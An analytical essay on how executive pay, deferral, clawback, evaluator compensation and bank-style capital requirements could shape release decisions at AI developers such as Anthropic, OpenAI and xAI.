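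British rules on deferred bonuses cover bankers whose decisions can seriously affect their bank's risk. Some senior managers previously had to wait up to seven years for part of their bonus, and then keep any shares for another six to twelve months. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, reduced the minimum wait to four years for everyone the deferral rules cover. According to the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a bank must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, so a banker with a £1 million bonus has to wait for £468,000 of it.

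The PRA had examined how long the bad results of bankers' decisions took to emerge. About 70% emerged within four years, but fewer than half within three. If harm from AI models emerged at the same rate, the executive in the example would need between about $190 million and $571 million at stake. Even this assumes that the company holds the full sum for four years. UK banks may release deferred pay gradually, and if a quarter becomes payable each year, a problem that surfaces after three and a half years can affect only the last quarter.

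Executives may also leave before the results of their decisions appear. De Angelis and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that competition for staff makes it easier to leave and harder for banks to tell skilful staff from those who merely took risks. A new employer can also offset a forfeiture by compensating a recruit for the deferred pay they gave up.

Evidence that deferring pay reduces risk is encouraging but limited. Kolasinski and Yang, as summarised by De Angelis and colleagues, found that American financial firms whose chief executives could cash out sooner had invested more in subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into financial trouble. The pay may not have caused the risk-taking, because a firm that wanted to grow quickly might have chosen both. Kleymenova and Tuna studied the British pay code of 2010, which required banks to defer part of their bonuses for at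 least three years. They found that UK banks came to add less risk to the financial system relative to other British companies, but not relative to banks in Europe or the United States.

### What waiting does to effort

Deferring pay also has a drawback, because people generally value money less if they have to wait for it. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, measured this in an experiment with 206 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers assessed real applications for small business loans that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session, an officer judged six applications under a randomly chosen pay scheme.

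The basic scheme paid an officer 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 for declining an application and nothing for approving a loan that went bad. A second scheme rewarded good loans and took away 100 rupees for each bad one. A third paid a bonus for every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid.

The bonus for every approval led loan officers to approve about 8 percentage points more loans than under the basic scheme. With the penalty, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan and approved only slightly fewer loans overall, so lending became more profitable. The penalty therefore reduced excessive risk-taking without making officers much more cautious than they should be. But loan officers see many defaults, whereas executives at an AI developer may never see the disaster they are supposed to prevent.

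Loan officers who earned a bonus for every approval also rated applications as less risky, even though the ratings didn't affect their pay. Cole and colleagues couldn't tell whether these officers had looked less carefully for problems, wanted to justify their approvals or had persuaded themselves that the loans were safe. If staff at AI developers respond similarly, a bonus for releasing models could distort both the risk assessment and the decision based on it.

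To measure effort, the researchers charged officers in some sessions to read extra sections of an application. Under the scheme with penalties, officers paid immediately bought 1.2 more sections than under the basic scheme. Delaying the same pay by 90 days eliminated this extra effort, and officers bought 0.5 fewer sections than under the basic scheme. Delay also weakened the bad incentive created by a bonus for every approval, as officers made more profitable loans when that bonus came later.

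The officers could earn only small sums, about one and a half times their hourly wage, and executives with large savings may be more patient. The experiment also leaves out the main benefit of deferring pay, which is that a company learns more while it waits, because the researchers already knew how each loan had turned out. They measured only the drawback of waiting, but that drawback is real and applies to the careful testing that a company most wants to encourage.

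### Malus and clawback

Malus cancels pay that someone has not yet received, and clawback recovers pay that they have. Malus is easier to apply because the company still has the money. To claw back a bonus, the company has to recover money that the executive may have spent or given away, and it may have to go to court. Becht and colleagues describe recovery as difficult, slow and often unsuccessful. Silicon Valley Bank paid bonuses to its staff hours before American regulators seized it in March 2023, and its executives had sold millions of dollars of shares in the preceding weeks. By then, only clawback or a lawsuit could have recovered the money.

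Much depends on what triggers the loss of pay. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of errors in the company's accounts. An AI model could cause enormous harm without an accounting error, so a developer would need a broader rule to cover it. A broad rule requires more judgement, and directors may be reluctant to take millions of dollars from colleagues when it is unclear who was to blame. Some British banks asked the Prudential Regulation Authority to define more precisely when they should cut a manager's pay after something goes wrong, but it declined because it wanted banks to be able to respond flexibly.

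British rules make it harder for bankers to avoid a pay cut by waiting until their deferred awards are paid. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects a bank to stop paying an employee's deferred awards while it investigates them, and allows it to cut awards from other years if the relevant ones have already been paid. Banks must also consider cutting the pay of more senior managers, who might otherwise blame a subordinate.

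Malus also gives people a reason to hide bad news. An executive who will receive $20 million in 2030 unless a serious flaw comes to light has a reason to keep it hidden until 2031. So does a safety specialist with deferred pay, who is often best placed to find the flaw. A company can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the original mistake, but it still has to discover the concealment.

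Cole and colleagues tested something similar to clawback in their experiment. They gave some loan officers 200 rupees at the start of a session and took money away if the officers' decisions lost more than they earned. These officers checked applications more carefully, but the effects were small and could have been due to chance. The officers could lose only what the researchers had just given them, so the result is weak evidence of how someone would react to the risk of losing their own savings.

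Goodhart and Lastra, whose proposal Becht and colleagues discuss, would go further than clawback. If a bank failed, everyone with inside information and influence over its decisions would face greater personal liability for its losses. This would include directors and activist shareholders, whom clawback doesn't reach. But at an AI developer, a director who could be ruined by a single release would have the same reason to block it as the executive with $500 million at stake.

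### Deferred shares and Credit Suisse

Banks award much of their deferred pay in shares. In Britain, at least half of a bonus must consist of shares or similar instruments. Becht and colleagues argue that this does not reduce risk-shifting, because a manager who has to wait five years for shares still profits from volatility. In their view, risk-shifting was a deeper problem in the 2008 crisis than the short-term thinking that governments blamed.

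Making executives hold their shares for longer can weaken their incentive to release a risky model without removing it. For example, an executive who holds 0.1% of the company and can sell before anyone discovers a disaster might gain $4 million by releasing now and $2 million by delaying. If the company makes the executive keep the shares for five years, a disaster would reduce their value, so releasing now would be worth $2 million and delaying $1.5 million. Deferral reduces the advantage of releasing now from $2 million to $0.5 million, but the executive still prefers it. Deferred shares stop executives from gaining at the expense of long-term shareholders, but they don't address harm that shareholders don't bear.

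Becht and colleagues' main case is Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in March 2023. It had adopted the reforms that regulators recommended after 2008, including deferred pay, clawback and a binding shareholder vote on pay. When 40% of shareholders opposed its pay report in 2017, the board lengthened deferral periods and required the chief executive to own 500,000 shares, up from 350,000. It also linked bonuses to measures such as return on shareholders' equity instead of the bank's capital, which protects lenders. Opposition fell below 20% in the next two years.

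In 2021 the bank lost about $5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had financed, collapsed. It also had to close funds linked to the lender Greensill, which left $10 billion of its clients' money frozen. Shareholders approved that year's pay report with only 53% of the vote, and the chair of the board's risk committee resigned. The bank still paid more than 2 billion Swiss francs in variable pay for 2021, because the board thought it would otherwise lose valuable staff.

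Credit Suisse is weaker evidence for the argument than Becht and colleagues suggest. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, found that the bank had paid more than 33 billion francs in variable pay over ten years in which it lost 2.1 billion in total. Bonuses depended more on what other banks were paying than on the bank's own results. If bonuses hardly depended on results, they can't have tied staff very closely to shareholders. Becht and colleagues also say the bank had adequate capital until the end, whereas risk-shifting is most tempting near insolvency. Poor management could explain much of what happened.

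The case shows that a bank can have all the recommended pay rules and still pay large bonuses after large losses. FINMA could object, but its pay rules let the bank depart from them if it explained why, and FINMA felt it lacked a firm enough legal basis to reject the explanations.

Becht and colleagues report that some supervisors defend the reforms, saying the rules gave them useful tools in particular cases. According to these supervisors, independent chairs of pay committees designed bonuses that depended on risk as well as profit, and resisted pressure from shareholders with the supervisors' encouragement. Supervisors also intervened over the size of bonus pools. Becht and colleagues accept that this happened, but think it depended on who was in charge and doubt it would work across the whole industry.

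### Debt-like pay

Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that a company owes a manager, such as a pension with no separate fund behind it. The manager may lose the money if the company fails but gets nothing extra if it does well.

In the earlier example, the failing bank could take a gamble that would, on average, gain its owners $7 and cost its creditors $9. A manager who owns 1% of the shares would gain 7 cents. If the bank also owes the manager 1% of its debt, the manager would lose 9 cents on the debt and be 2 cents worse off overall. This is 1% of the gamble's expected $2 loss, so the manager has a reason to reject it.

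In *Inside Debt* (2011), Edmans and Liu compared paying managers partly in company debt with paying them a bonus for keeping the company solvent. A manager loses the whole bonus if the company fails, however much is left for creditors, whereas a manager who holds debt has a reason to preserve as much of the company's value as possible even when failure is likely. Edmans and Liu also found that in most cases a manager should hold a larger percentage of the shares than of the debt, rather than equal percentages, because shares also encourage managers to work hard at increasing profits.

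*Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro, 2015) proposes a version that works before a company fails. It would link a banker's pay to the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default. The price rises when investors think the bank has become riskier, and the banker's pay would then fall. The paper also provides evidence that investors expect banks to take less risk when executives hold debt-like pay. But a bank might not adopt the idea. In the paper's model, if the government insures deposits or lenders don't notice the danger, a riskier bank can still borrow cheaply, so its shareholders have no reason to pay managers to be careful.

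Becht and colleagues recommend paying bankers partly in bonds that lose their value or turn into shares when a bank gets into serious trouble. When UBS took over Credit Suisse, holders of such bonds lost all $17 billion, while shareholders received something and senior managers kept most of their pay from earlier years. If the managers' deferred pay had been in these bonds, they would have lost it without a board decision or a lawsuit. An official European report made a similar recommendation in 2012. Since 2010, American regulators have been required to restrict pay that encourages inappropriate risks, but they have never agreed on final rules.

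At an AI developer, debt-like pay would work only if the disaster bankrupted the company. The disaster in the worked example would bankrupt it, because it causes far more harm than the company can pay for. Debt-like pay would then have the same effect as the deferred sum D, and the executive would again need between $133 million and $400 million at stake. But if the victims couldn't prove the model had harmed them, the company would survive and the executive would lose nothing.

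Debt-like pay could even encourage a hasty release, if executives think that falling behind a competitor is the greater threat to their company's survival.

### Bonuses for safety

A company can also reward safety directly, for example by paying a bonus when accidents fall, but people tend to concentrate on whatever the bonus measures. Holmström and Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure the results of only one, a larger bonus for that task leads the employee to spend less time on the other. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, for instance, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. When the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary and no bonus.

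A well-known example is the drilling company Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. Part of Transocean's executive bonuses depended on the number and potential severity of safety incidents across the company. In spring 2011, the company told its shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history by these measures. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

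The bonuses may have had nothing to do with the explosion. But the company could report a record year because its measures mostly reflected common accidents, such as falls and injured hands, and the number of such accidents is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. A manager could earn the bonus by making sure workers wore gloves and held handrails, without spending any more time on the equipment that prevents a blowout.

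Adding disasters to the measure used to set bonuses isn't enough, because disasters are too rare. In the worked example, a company that releases the model immediately has a 98% chance of avoiding disaster, and one that delays for safety work has a 99.5% chance. If both avoid it, as they probably will, a bonus based on results pays staff the same at both companies. A company could instead base bonuses on a measure of safety work, such as the number of tests staff complete before a release. But staff can complete many easy tests and neglect the difficult one that might have revealed a serious problem.

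### Fixed salaries and the bonus cap

If bonuses are hard to design, a company could rely more on fixed salaries. The European Union took a similar approach in 2014, when it limited bankers' variable pay to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed, to give them less reason to take excessive risks.

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, found that banks made up for the bonus cap by raising fixed pay. They found no reduction in banks' risk, although they called their evidence "only suggestive". Their earlier draft, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), covered executives at 45 major EU banks and reported many signs that risk had increased. *Study on Europe's top bankers*, published by IWH, the German research institute where the three worked, offers one possible explanation. In it, Koetter compared fixed pay to insurance, because bankers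 receive it whether or not their work succeeds. A banker with a high salary and a small bonus has less to lose when a risk goes wrong.

iff (2016), a research institute in Hamburg, reached a more favourable conclusion in a study that the European Commission published with its review of the rules. It judged deferral, malus and the cap to be effective incentives. But the cap had been in force for only about two years, which is less time than most of the bad outcomes in the PRA's later analysis took to appear.

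Britain abolished the cap on 31 October 2023, while the EU kept it. De Angelis and colleagues compared British and EU banks before and after the change. They argue that removing the cap was a better test than introducing it, because its introduction forced few banks outside Britain to change their pay and coincided with other new regulations and the aftermath of the eurozone debt crisis.

Variable pay for top managers at British banks rose by 32.1% relative to the EU banks, and their fixed pay fell by 15.4%. The banks borrowed more, and their share prices became more sensitive to movements in the stock market, but risk specific to each bank did not increase. This fits the theory that managers with more variable pay prefer market-wide risks, because they can protect their own wealth against such risks by trading.

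De Angelis and colleagues found little evidence that the risk of rare, very large losses had increased. This kind of risk matters most for AI developers, but the result may not apply to them. Banks face much stricter rules on capital and supervision than before 2008, which may have prevented managers from taking such risks whatever their pay. It may also be too early to tell, since the cost of insuring British banks' debt against default showed weak signs of rising from early 2025.

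## Pay at AI developers and proposals to change it

American companies must publish what they pay their top executives once their shares trade on a stock exchange. Outsiders therefore knew little about pay at the independent AI developers until 2026, when Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public.

### What Anthropic pays

The fullest record is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Only $654,167 of this was salary. About three-quarters came as stock options and restricted stock units (promises of shares once the holder meets certain conditions). The president, Daniela Amodei, received $16.41 million in much the same form.

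Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received $720,250 that year, but had joined in 2024 with options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, and at that price the options would be worth over $1.1 billion. The share price would have to fall by more than 98% to make them worthless, so they give Rao little more reason to take risks than shares would.

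The restricted stock units required the holder to stay at Anthropic for a set time and the company's registration for its stock market listing to take effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) describes the same two conditions for staff, most of whose awards require four years' service. The listing counted as a "performance condition", although it had nothing to do with how well or safely anyone worked. If anything, it gave staff a reason to fear whatever might delay the listing, including a public warning from a colleague. Neither Financial Express nor NDTV Profit reports a condition tied to safety.

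Anthropic has a clawback policy, which Financial Express says lets the company recover pay after it corrects its accounts. A harmful release alone wouldn't trigger such a policy. The company also bans executives from hedging their shares, for example by buying contracts that pay out if the price falls. The ban is useful for safety because an executive who had hedged would lose less money if a disaster lowered the share price.

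If Anthropic dismisses either of the Amodeis without cause, it owes them two years' salary and treats them as having worked another year towards their share awards. This slightly reduces their financial loss if they are dismissed for refusing a release. It would also pay a chief executive dismissed after a reckless release, unless the company could show cause.

The people who oversee the executives are paid much less, and in a different form. Anthropic's outside directors get most of their pay in shares, while the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, get only cash. Financial Express reports that the trustees' pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and that they aren't allowed to own its shares.

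| Role at Anthropic | Yearly cash | Interest in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and president | $1.38 million salary | About $20 billion in shares each, at $83 |
| Chief financial officer | $1.25 million salary | Options and share awards worth over $1 billion, at $83 |
| Outside directors | $100,000, plus committee fees | $325,000 in new share awards each year |
| Trustees | $400,000, or $425,000 for the chair | None allowed |

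Staff could sell some of their shares even before the listing. *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, in The Decoder, reports that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the holdings of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders must now wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the founders up to 365. These waiting periods are meant to keep too many shares from being sold at once. They are shorter than the four years that British banks must wait before paying out deferred bonuses.

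### Other developers

OpenAI also pays its staff heavily in shares. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of them to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned none. Owning no shares removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though a chief executive can want a company to grow for other reasons.

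Employees' shares may have influenced what happened after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how staff who held valuable equity joined investors in demanding his return. He was back within five days. A planned share sale that would have let staff cash out was in doubt at the time. But many also admired Altman or feared the company would fall apart, so it's hard to say how much the money influenced them.

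Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, received $10.9 million for 2025, including $8.8 million for personal security, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). Another official measure, which includes changes in the value of shares he had not yet received, puts his pay at $213.9 million. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg takes a $1 salary and owns a large part of the company. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so a delayed AI model should affect their share prices less than a similar delay would affect Anthropic's. A model tester paid in Alphabet shares therefore has a weaker financial reason to play down a problem than one paid in Anthropic shares.

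Elon Musk's pay arrangement at SpaceX is the most extreme. He received $54,080 as chief executive in 2025, but Mint reports that the company has promised him more shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. Neither milestone concerns the safety of xAI's models. Because the award pays only after extraordinary success, it rewards long shots, much like an option that is far from profit. However, Musk already owns so much of SpaceX that the award may make little difference to how he runs xAI.

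### Should the people who test models own shares?

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued that paying staff in shares is a basic failure of safety. Nearly everyone at the leading developers receives much of their pay this way, including those who judge whether a model is safe to build and release. If they warn of a danger and the company stops, their shares will probably lose value. Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash.

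An evaluator who owns shares in the company has the largest conflict of interest when the findings are most important. Suppose an evaluator owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. A delay that costs the company $2 billion would cost the evaluator less than $7,000, which is unlikely to sway anyone. But evidence that the company can't safely sell its next generation of models might cut the share price by a fifth, which would cost the evaluator $1 million.

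Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares need not cost a developer much. If an evaluator earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares, the developer would need $600,000 in cash to replace them, or $30 million a year for a team of 50. The evaluators might lose more. Anthropic's shares were worth $17.66 at the end of 2025 and $83 less than a year later, so someone who took $600,000 in cash instead of shares would have missed a gain of about $2.2 million. A developer might have to offer higher pay to keep good people in these jobs. It would also have to decide what happens to shares that evaluators already own, since someone who moves from engineering to evaluation may already hold millions of dollars' worth.

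Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported the strongest objection he knew of. Evaluators who own shares lose money by giving a warning, so colleagues have more reason to believe them. Ordinary pay also shows that evaluators are ordinary employees, so other staff may feel some loyalty to them and accept a costly decision that they would resent from a separate safety group.

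In a well-run company, none of this should matter, because evaluators would estimate the risk as accurately as they could and the company would then do what it had already said it would do at that level of risk. Greenblatt agreed, but didn't expect companies to work so well. He thought much depends on whether evaluators are failing to give warnings or companies are failing to heed them. He thought the case for giving evaluators shares would be fairly good if they were all incorruptible. Given how AI companies are, he concluded that they should ideally pay evaluators in cash.

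That conclusion seems right. A warning is more convincing when it costs someone $1 million to give it, but that person is also less likely to give it. The bias may be unconscious. The Indian loan officers rated applications as less risky when they earned a bonus for every approval, and an evaluator with shares could likewise sincerely believe that a worrying result was a fluke and never mention it to colleagues.

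Evaluators paid in cash would still depend on the company for their jobs and work among people whose wealth depends on the release. The executives who decide whether to release a model usually own far more shares than the evaluators, so a change that excluded executives would improve the advice they receive without changing their own incentives. Anthropic already applies Scholl's principle to its trustees, but they learn about a model's risks mainly from reports that shareholders have written.

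Someone who earns nothing from a release may also become too cautious, as drug regulators sometimes do. This danger is smaller for evaluators than for decision-makers, because evaluators estimate how large a risk is and someone else weighs it against the benefits.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Fear of losing shares can also keep employees quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

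After the terms became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. The company told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. It also released most former staff from their promise not to criticise the company.

OpenAI's threat may have kept people silent without the company ever carrying it out. This matters for proposals to cancel pay after a dangerous release, because a company that can take shares from a reckless executive may also be able to take them from a critic. To prevent this, the company's rules would need to state exactly what can trigger the loss and keep the decision away from the people being criticized.

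California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop staff who work on catastrophic risk from reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't give these staff a general right to criticise their employer in public.

### Paying for security at Microsoft

Microsoft has tied part of its senior leaders' pay to one form of safety, cybersecurity. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's systems and read the emails of senior American officials. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. In response, Microsoft based one-third of the individual performance portion of these leaders' bonuses on their cybersecurity work, starting in July 2024.

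Microsoft has disclosed one clear financial consequence. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay rose by 63% that year to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. It rose again the following year, to $96.5 million.

The bonus may still have affected how managers spent their time, particularly since Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, but this is hard to judge from outside. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations, but nobody knows how many other attacks the extra work prevented. The amounts show that a penalty can attract a lot of attention and still be small compared with an executive's share awards.

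The EU Code of Practice is less specific. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is that the staff who assess and reduce serious risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to "encourage an unbiased assessment". Paying them in cash would fit this well, but a company could also argue that it meets the standard in another way.

### A forfeiture rule for releases

Developers already have most of what they would need to apply malus, the cancellation of pay not yet received, to release decisions. Anthropic's restricted stock units depended on continued service and on the listing, so the company could add a safety condition to future awards. The sums are also large enough. In the earlier example, an executive with a bonus of 0.1% of the company's gain needed between $133 million and $400 million at stake to choose a delay. That amount would be unrealistic for most bankers,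 but the restricted stock units that Rao received in February 2026 were worth about $155 million at the listing price.

The rule should cover everyone who can approve a release or affect the evidence for it, including the executives who set the release date and the managers who decide how long testers have. It would make less sense for the testers, because someone who might lose a lot of money after a disaster has a reason to overstate risks. Cash pay and a secure job would suit them better.

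Executives could forfeit pay when a model causes actual harm, but serious harm is rare and may be impossible to trace to a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards should set clear consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard, which is easier to observe. The forfeiture can also be far smaller. The executive in the example gains $2 million by releasing now instead of later. If the company has a 50% chance of discovering that the executive skipped a required test to do so, a forfeiture of just over $4 million is enough to remove the financial incentive.

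A pay rule based on conduct works like the negligence rule for accidents. People who take the required precautions keep their pay even if the model later causes harm, so they have no reason to refuse every risk. But they may follow the procedure only on paper and choose tests that the model will pass. The rule should therefore also cover misleading the people who approve the release, for instance by leaving a bad result out of the risk report. Harm could then trigger an investigation instead of automatically cancelling pay. The incident report that SB 53 requires could also trigger a freeze on the awards of those involved until the investigation ends.

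Executives shouldn't judge one another, so at Anthropic the natural judge would be the board's safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, which would make it easier to connect the two committees' work. But as outside directors, both are due to receive most of their pay in shares. The trustees have no such interest and could review the safety committee's decision, provided they could question staff directly and see the original test results.

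Nobody has good data on how long harm from an AI model takes to appear. Most people stop using a model when a better one arrives, perhaps within a year, but a thief who copies it can keep it indefinitely. Four years, the minimum deferral period for British bankers' pay, is a reasonable starting point. Anthropic's awards would need some adjustment to meet it. Dario Amodei's 2025 units vest quarterly, so a problem that surfaced after two and a half years would affect only the last few portions.

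Concealment takes more care. Suppose an executive with $20 million in deferred pay learns of a serious flaw in a released model. Reporting it would cost half the deferred pay, or $10 million. Hiding it would cost all $20 million if anyone found out, and the chance of that is 40%, which makes an average loss of $8 million. The executive does better by hiding it. If an honest report cost only $5 million, reporting would be the better choice. In general, with r as the cost of reporting, c as the cost of being caught and q as the chance of being caught, people have a financial reason to report when:

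r < q × c

A company can lower r by promising leniency to people who come forward quickly. It can raise q by protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders test its models, but it can't raise c above what the executive has left to lose.

A company should not pay anyone for hurrying a release or for postponing one, since paying for postponement could encourage needless delay. Sharma suggests that boards ask before a launch how a 90-day delay would affect the company's finances and pay. If the delay would make executives miss a sales target and lose their bonuses, the board could extend the target by 90 days whenever the delay was for safety. This would give executives less reason to resist a useful delay without rewarding them for a needless one.

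### Founders who are already rich

None of these sums would mean much to Anthropic's founders. Each of the seven held about 240 million shares before the listing, Financial Express reports, and sold 3,378,378 in it. Dario Amodei's sale brought in $280.41 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*, and was about 1.4% of his holding. The restricted stock units he has received since June 2025 were worth about $384 million at the listing price, or roughly 2% of what he owns, so a $10 million safety bonus would matter little.

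But shares also give a founder a great deal to lose. Suppose a founder owns $20 billion of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a disaster would make those shares worthless. Using the figures from the worked example, the founder's part of the $4 billion gain from releasing now is about $53 million, while a 2% chance of losing $20 billion costs $400 million on average. If the company delays, the founder gains about $27 million and loses $100 million on average. On these numbers the founder should withhold the model, which is more cautious than society would want.

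Competition can reverse this. If the founder believes that even a short delay would let competitors take 2% of the company's value, delaying costs another $400 million and releasing now becomes the better choice. Withholding the model might cost even more. Founders' beliefs about their competitors and the chance of disaster could therefore matter far more than anything a pay committee offers them. The heads of American banks also had fortunes in their own banks' shares before 2008, but this didn't help them see the danger.

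The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at the listing price. This could make them care more about the share price, because a donor can use a second billion dollars to pay for as much medicine or research as the first, while someone who spends money only on themselves has little use for it. Canelakes notes that Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, and that the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. About half of employees take part in a scheme under which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they pledge to charity, so the value of their giving also rises and falls with the share price.

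A donor who cares about the world should also care about avoiding a catastrophe, and may not need to be paid to do so. For founders who do respond to money, the most useful rule may be one that makes them keep their shares for longer. Their shares discourage a dangerous release only while they still own them, and they will be free to sell by November 2027 at the latest. A longer holding period would keep them exposed to the results of their decisions, but it would have to cover gifts as well as sales, so charities would have to wait for the money.

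## How reserves make a firm pay for the risks it takes

Pay incentives act on individuals, and some of the people who matter most are too rich for a bonus to influence them. A reserve requirement makes a company keep more of its own money available to cover losses, so its owners have more to lose from a bad decision, whoever makes it. Banks have the longest experience with such rules, which they call capital requirements.

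### What bank capital is

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. Suppose a bank makes $100 million of loans, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. The $8 million is its capital, and the bank has lent it out with the deposits rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. It counts as capital because, unlike the deposits, it came with no promise that the bank would pay anything back.

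If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the bank can still repay every depositor, and the shareholders have $3 million left. If borrowers fail to repay $12 million, the shareholders lose their $8 million, and the depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose the other $4 million. If the bank had $15 million of capital, the shareholders would bear the whole $12 million loss.

Capital also changes which risks the owners want to take. The failing bank described earlier had assets of $30 and debts of $30, and its owners wanted to spend $10 on a project with a 10% chance of returning $80. If the bank owed only $20, the owners would have $10 of capital in it. They would end up with $80 if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed, because the bank's remaining $20 would all go to its creditors. On average they would have $8, less than the $10 they started with, so they would turn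 the project down. With these figures, they would do so once their capital was above about $7.80.

Most banks have much less than that relative to their size. Becht and colleagues put a typical bank's leverage at about 10 to 1, far higher than most other companies'.

An AI developer funded by shareholders has plenty of capital by a bank's standards, but much of it is in chips, data centres and models. These might be worth far less after a disaster, just when victims needed compensation. A reserve meant to pay victims would have to hold safer assets, such as government bonds, and the company would have to be unable to spend it on anything else.

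### Matching capital to risk

The simplest capital rule is a flat one, such as $8 of capital for every $100 of assets. Its weakness is that it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling start-up. Kim and Santomero (1988), in *Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation*, showed how a bank can defeat such a rule. Owners who have to put in more of their own money earn a lower return on it. Owners who don't mind risk can raise the return again by having the bank switch to riskier loans, which need no extra capital. Although the bank then borrows less, it may still be too likely to fail.

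Risk weights are meant to prevent this. The bank multiplies each asset's value by a percentage that reflects its risk, and must hold capital in proportion to the total. If the minimum is 8%, a $100 loan weighted at 100% needs $8 of capital, a $100 loan weighted at 50% needs $4, and a bond weighted at zero needs none.

Kim and Santomero worked out how much capital each asset should need. Suppose a bank that is safe enough for the regulator can earn its owners an average return of at most E. If deposits cost the bank d, and an asset earns u on average, the owners should have to fund this share of the asset:

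(u − d) ÷ (E − d)

If deposits cost 3% and E is 13%, the owners must fund 10% of an asset that earns 4%, and 20% of an asset that earns 5%. Both assets then earn the owners exactly 13% on their money, so they can't get a higher return by switching to the riskier one. The regulator needs to know what each asset earns on average, how much its value varies and how closely the assets' values move together, but not the owners' appetite for risk, which isn't in the formula.

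Banks move their money towards assets with low weights. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco pointed out in 1992 that this is desirable only if the weights reflect the true risk. Regulators now have safeguards in case they don't. One is the leverage ratio, a minimum that doesn't depend on risk. Another applies to banks that calculate weights with their own models. Such a bank's risk-weighted total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give, according to Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*.

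### Capital against defective products

Releasing a harmful AI model has little in common with making a bad loan. It is more like what banks call operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, system failures, mistakes and lawsuits. The international standard is in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, which lists product defects and model errors among the causes of such losses. It is part of Basel III, the set of bank rules that regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis. The formula is:

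Required capital = size component × loss factor

The bank calculates a measure of its business from its accounts and averages it over three years. The size component is 12% of the first €1 billion of that measure, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For a bank whose measure is €35 billion, the size component is €5.37 billion.

The loss factor depends on the bank's record. Let C be the size component and A be 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. Then, with ln as the natural logarithm and e as roughly 2.718:

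Loss factor = ln(e − 1 + (A ÷ C)^0.8)

The factor is 1 when A equals C. For the bank in the example, this happens when losses average €358 million a year. Suppose that bank then sells a defective product and loses an extra €5 billion, which adds €500 million to its ten-year average:

| Average yearly losses | Loss factor | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €2.9 billion |
| €358 million | 1.00 | €5.4 billion |
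| €858 million | 1.32 | €7.1 billion |

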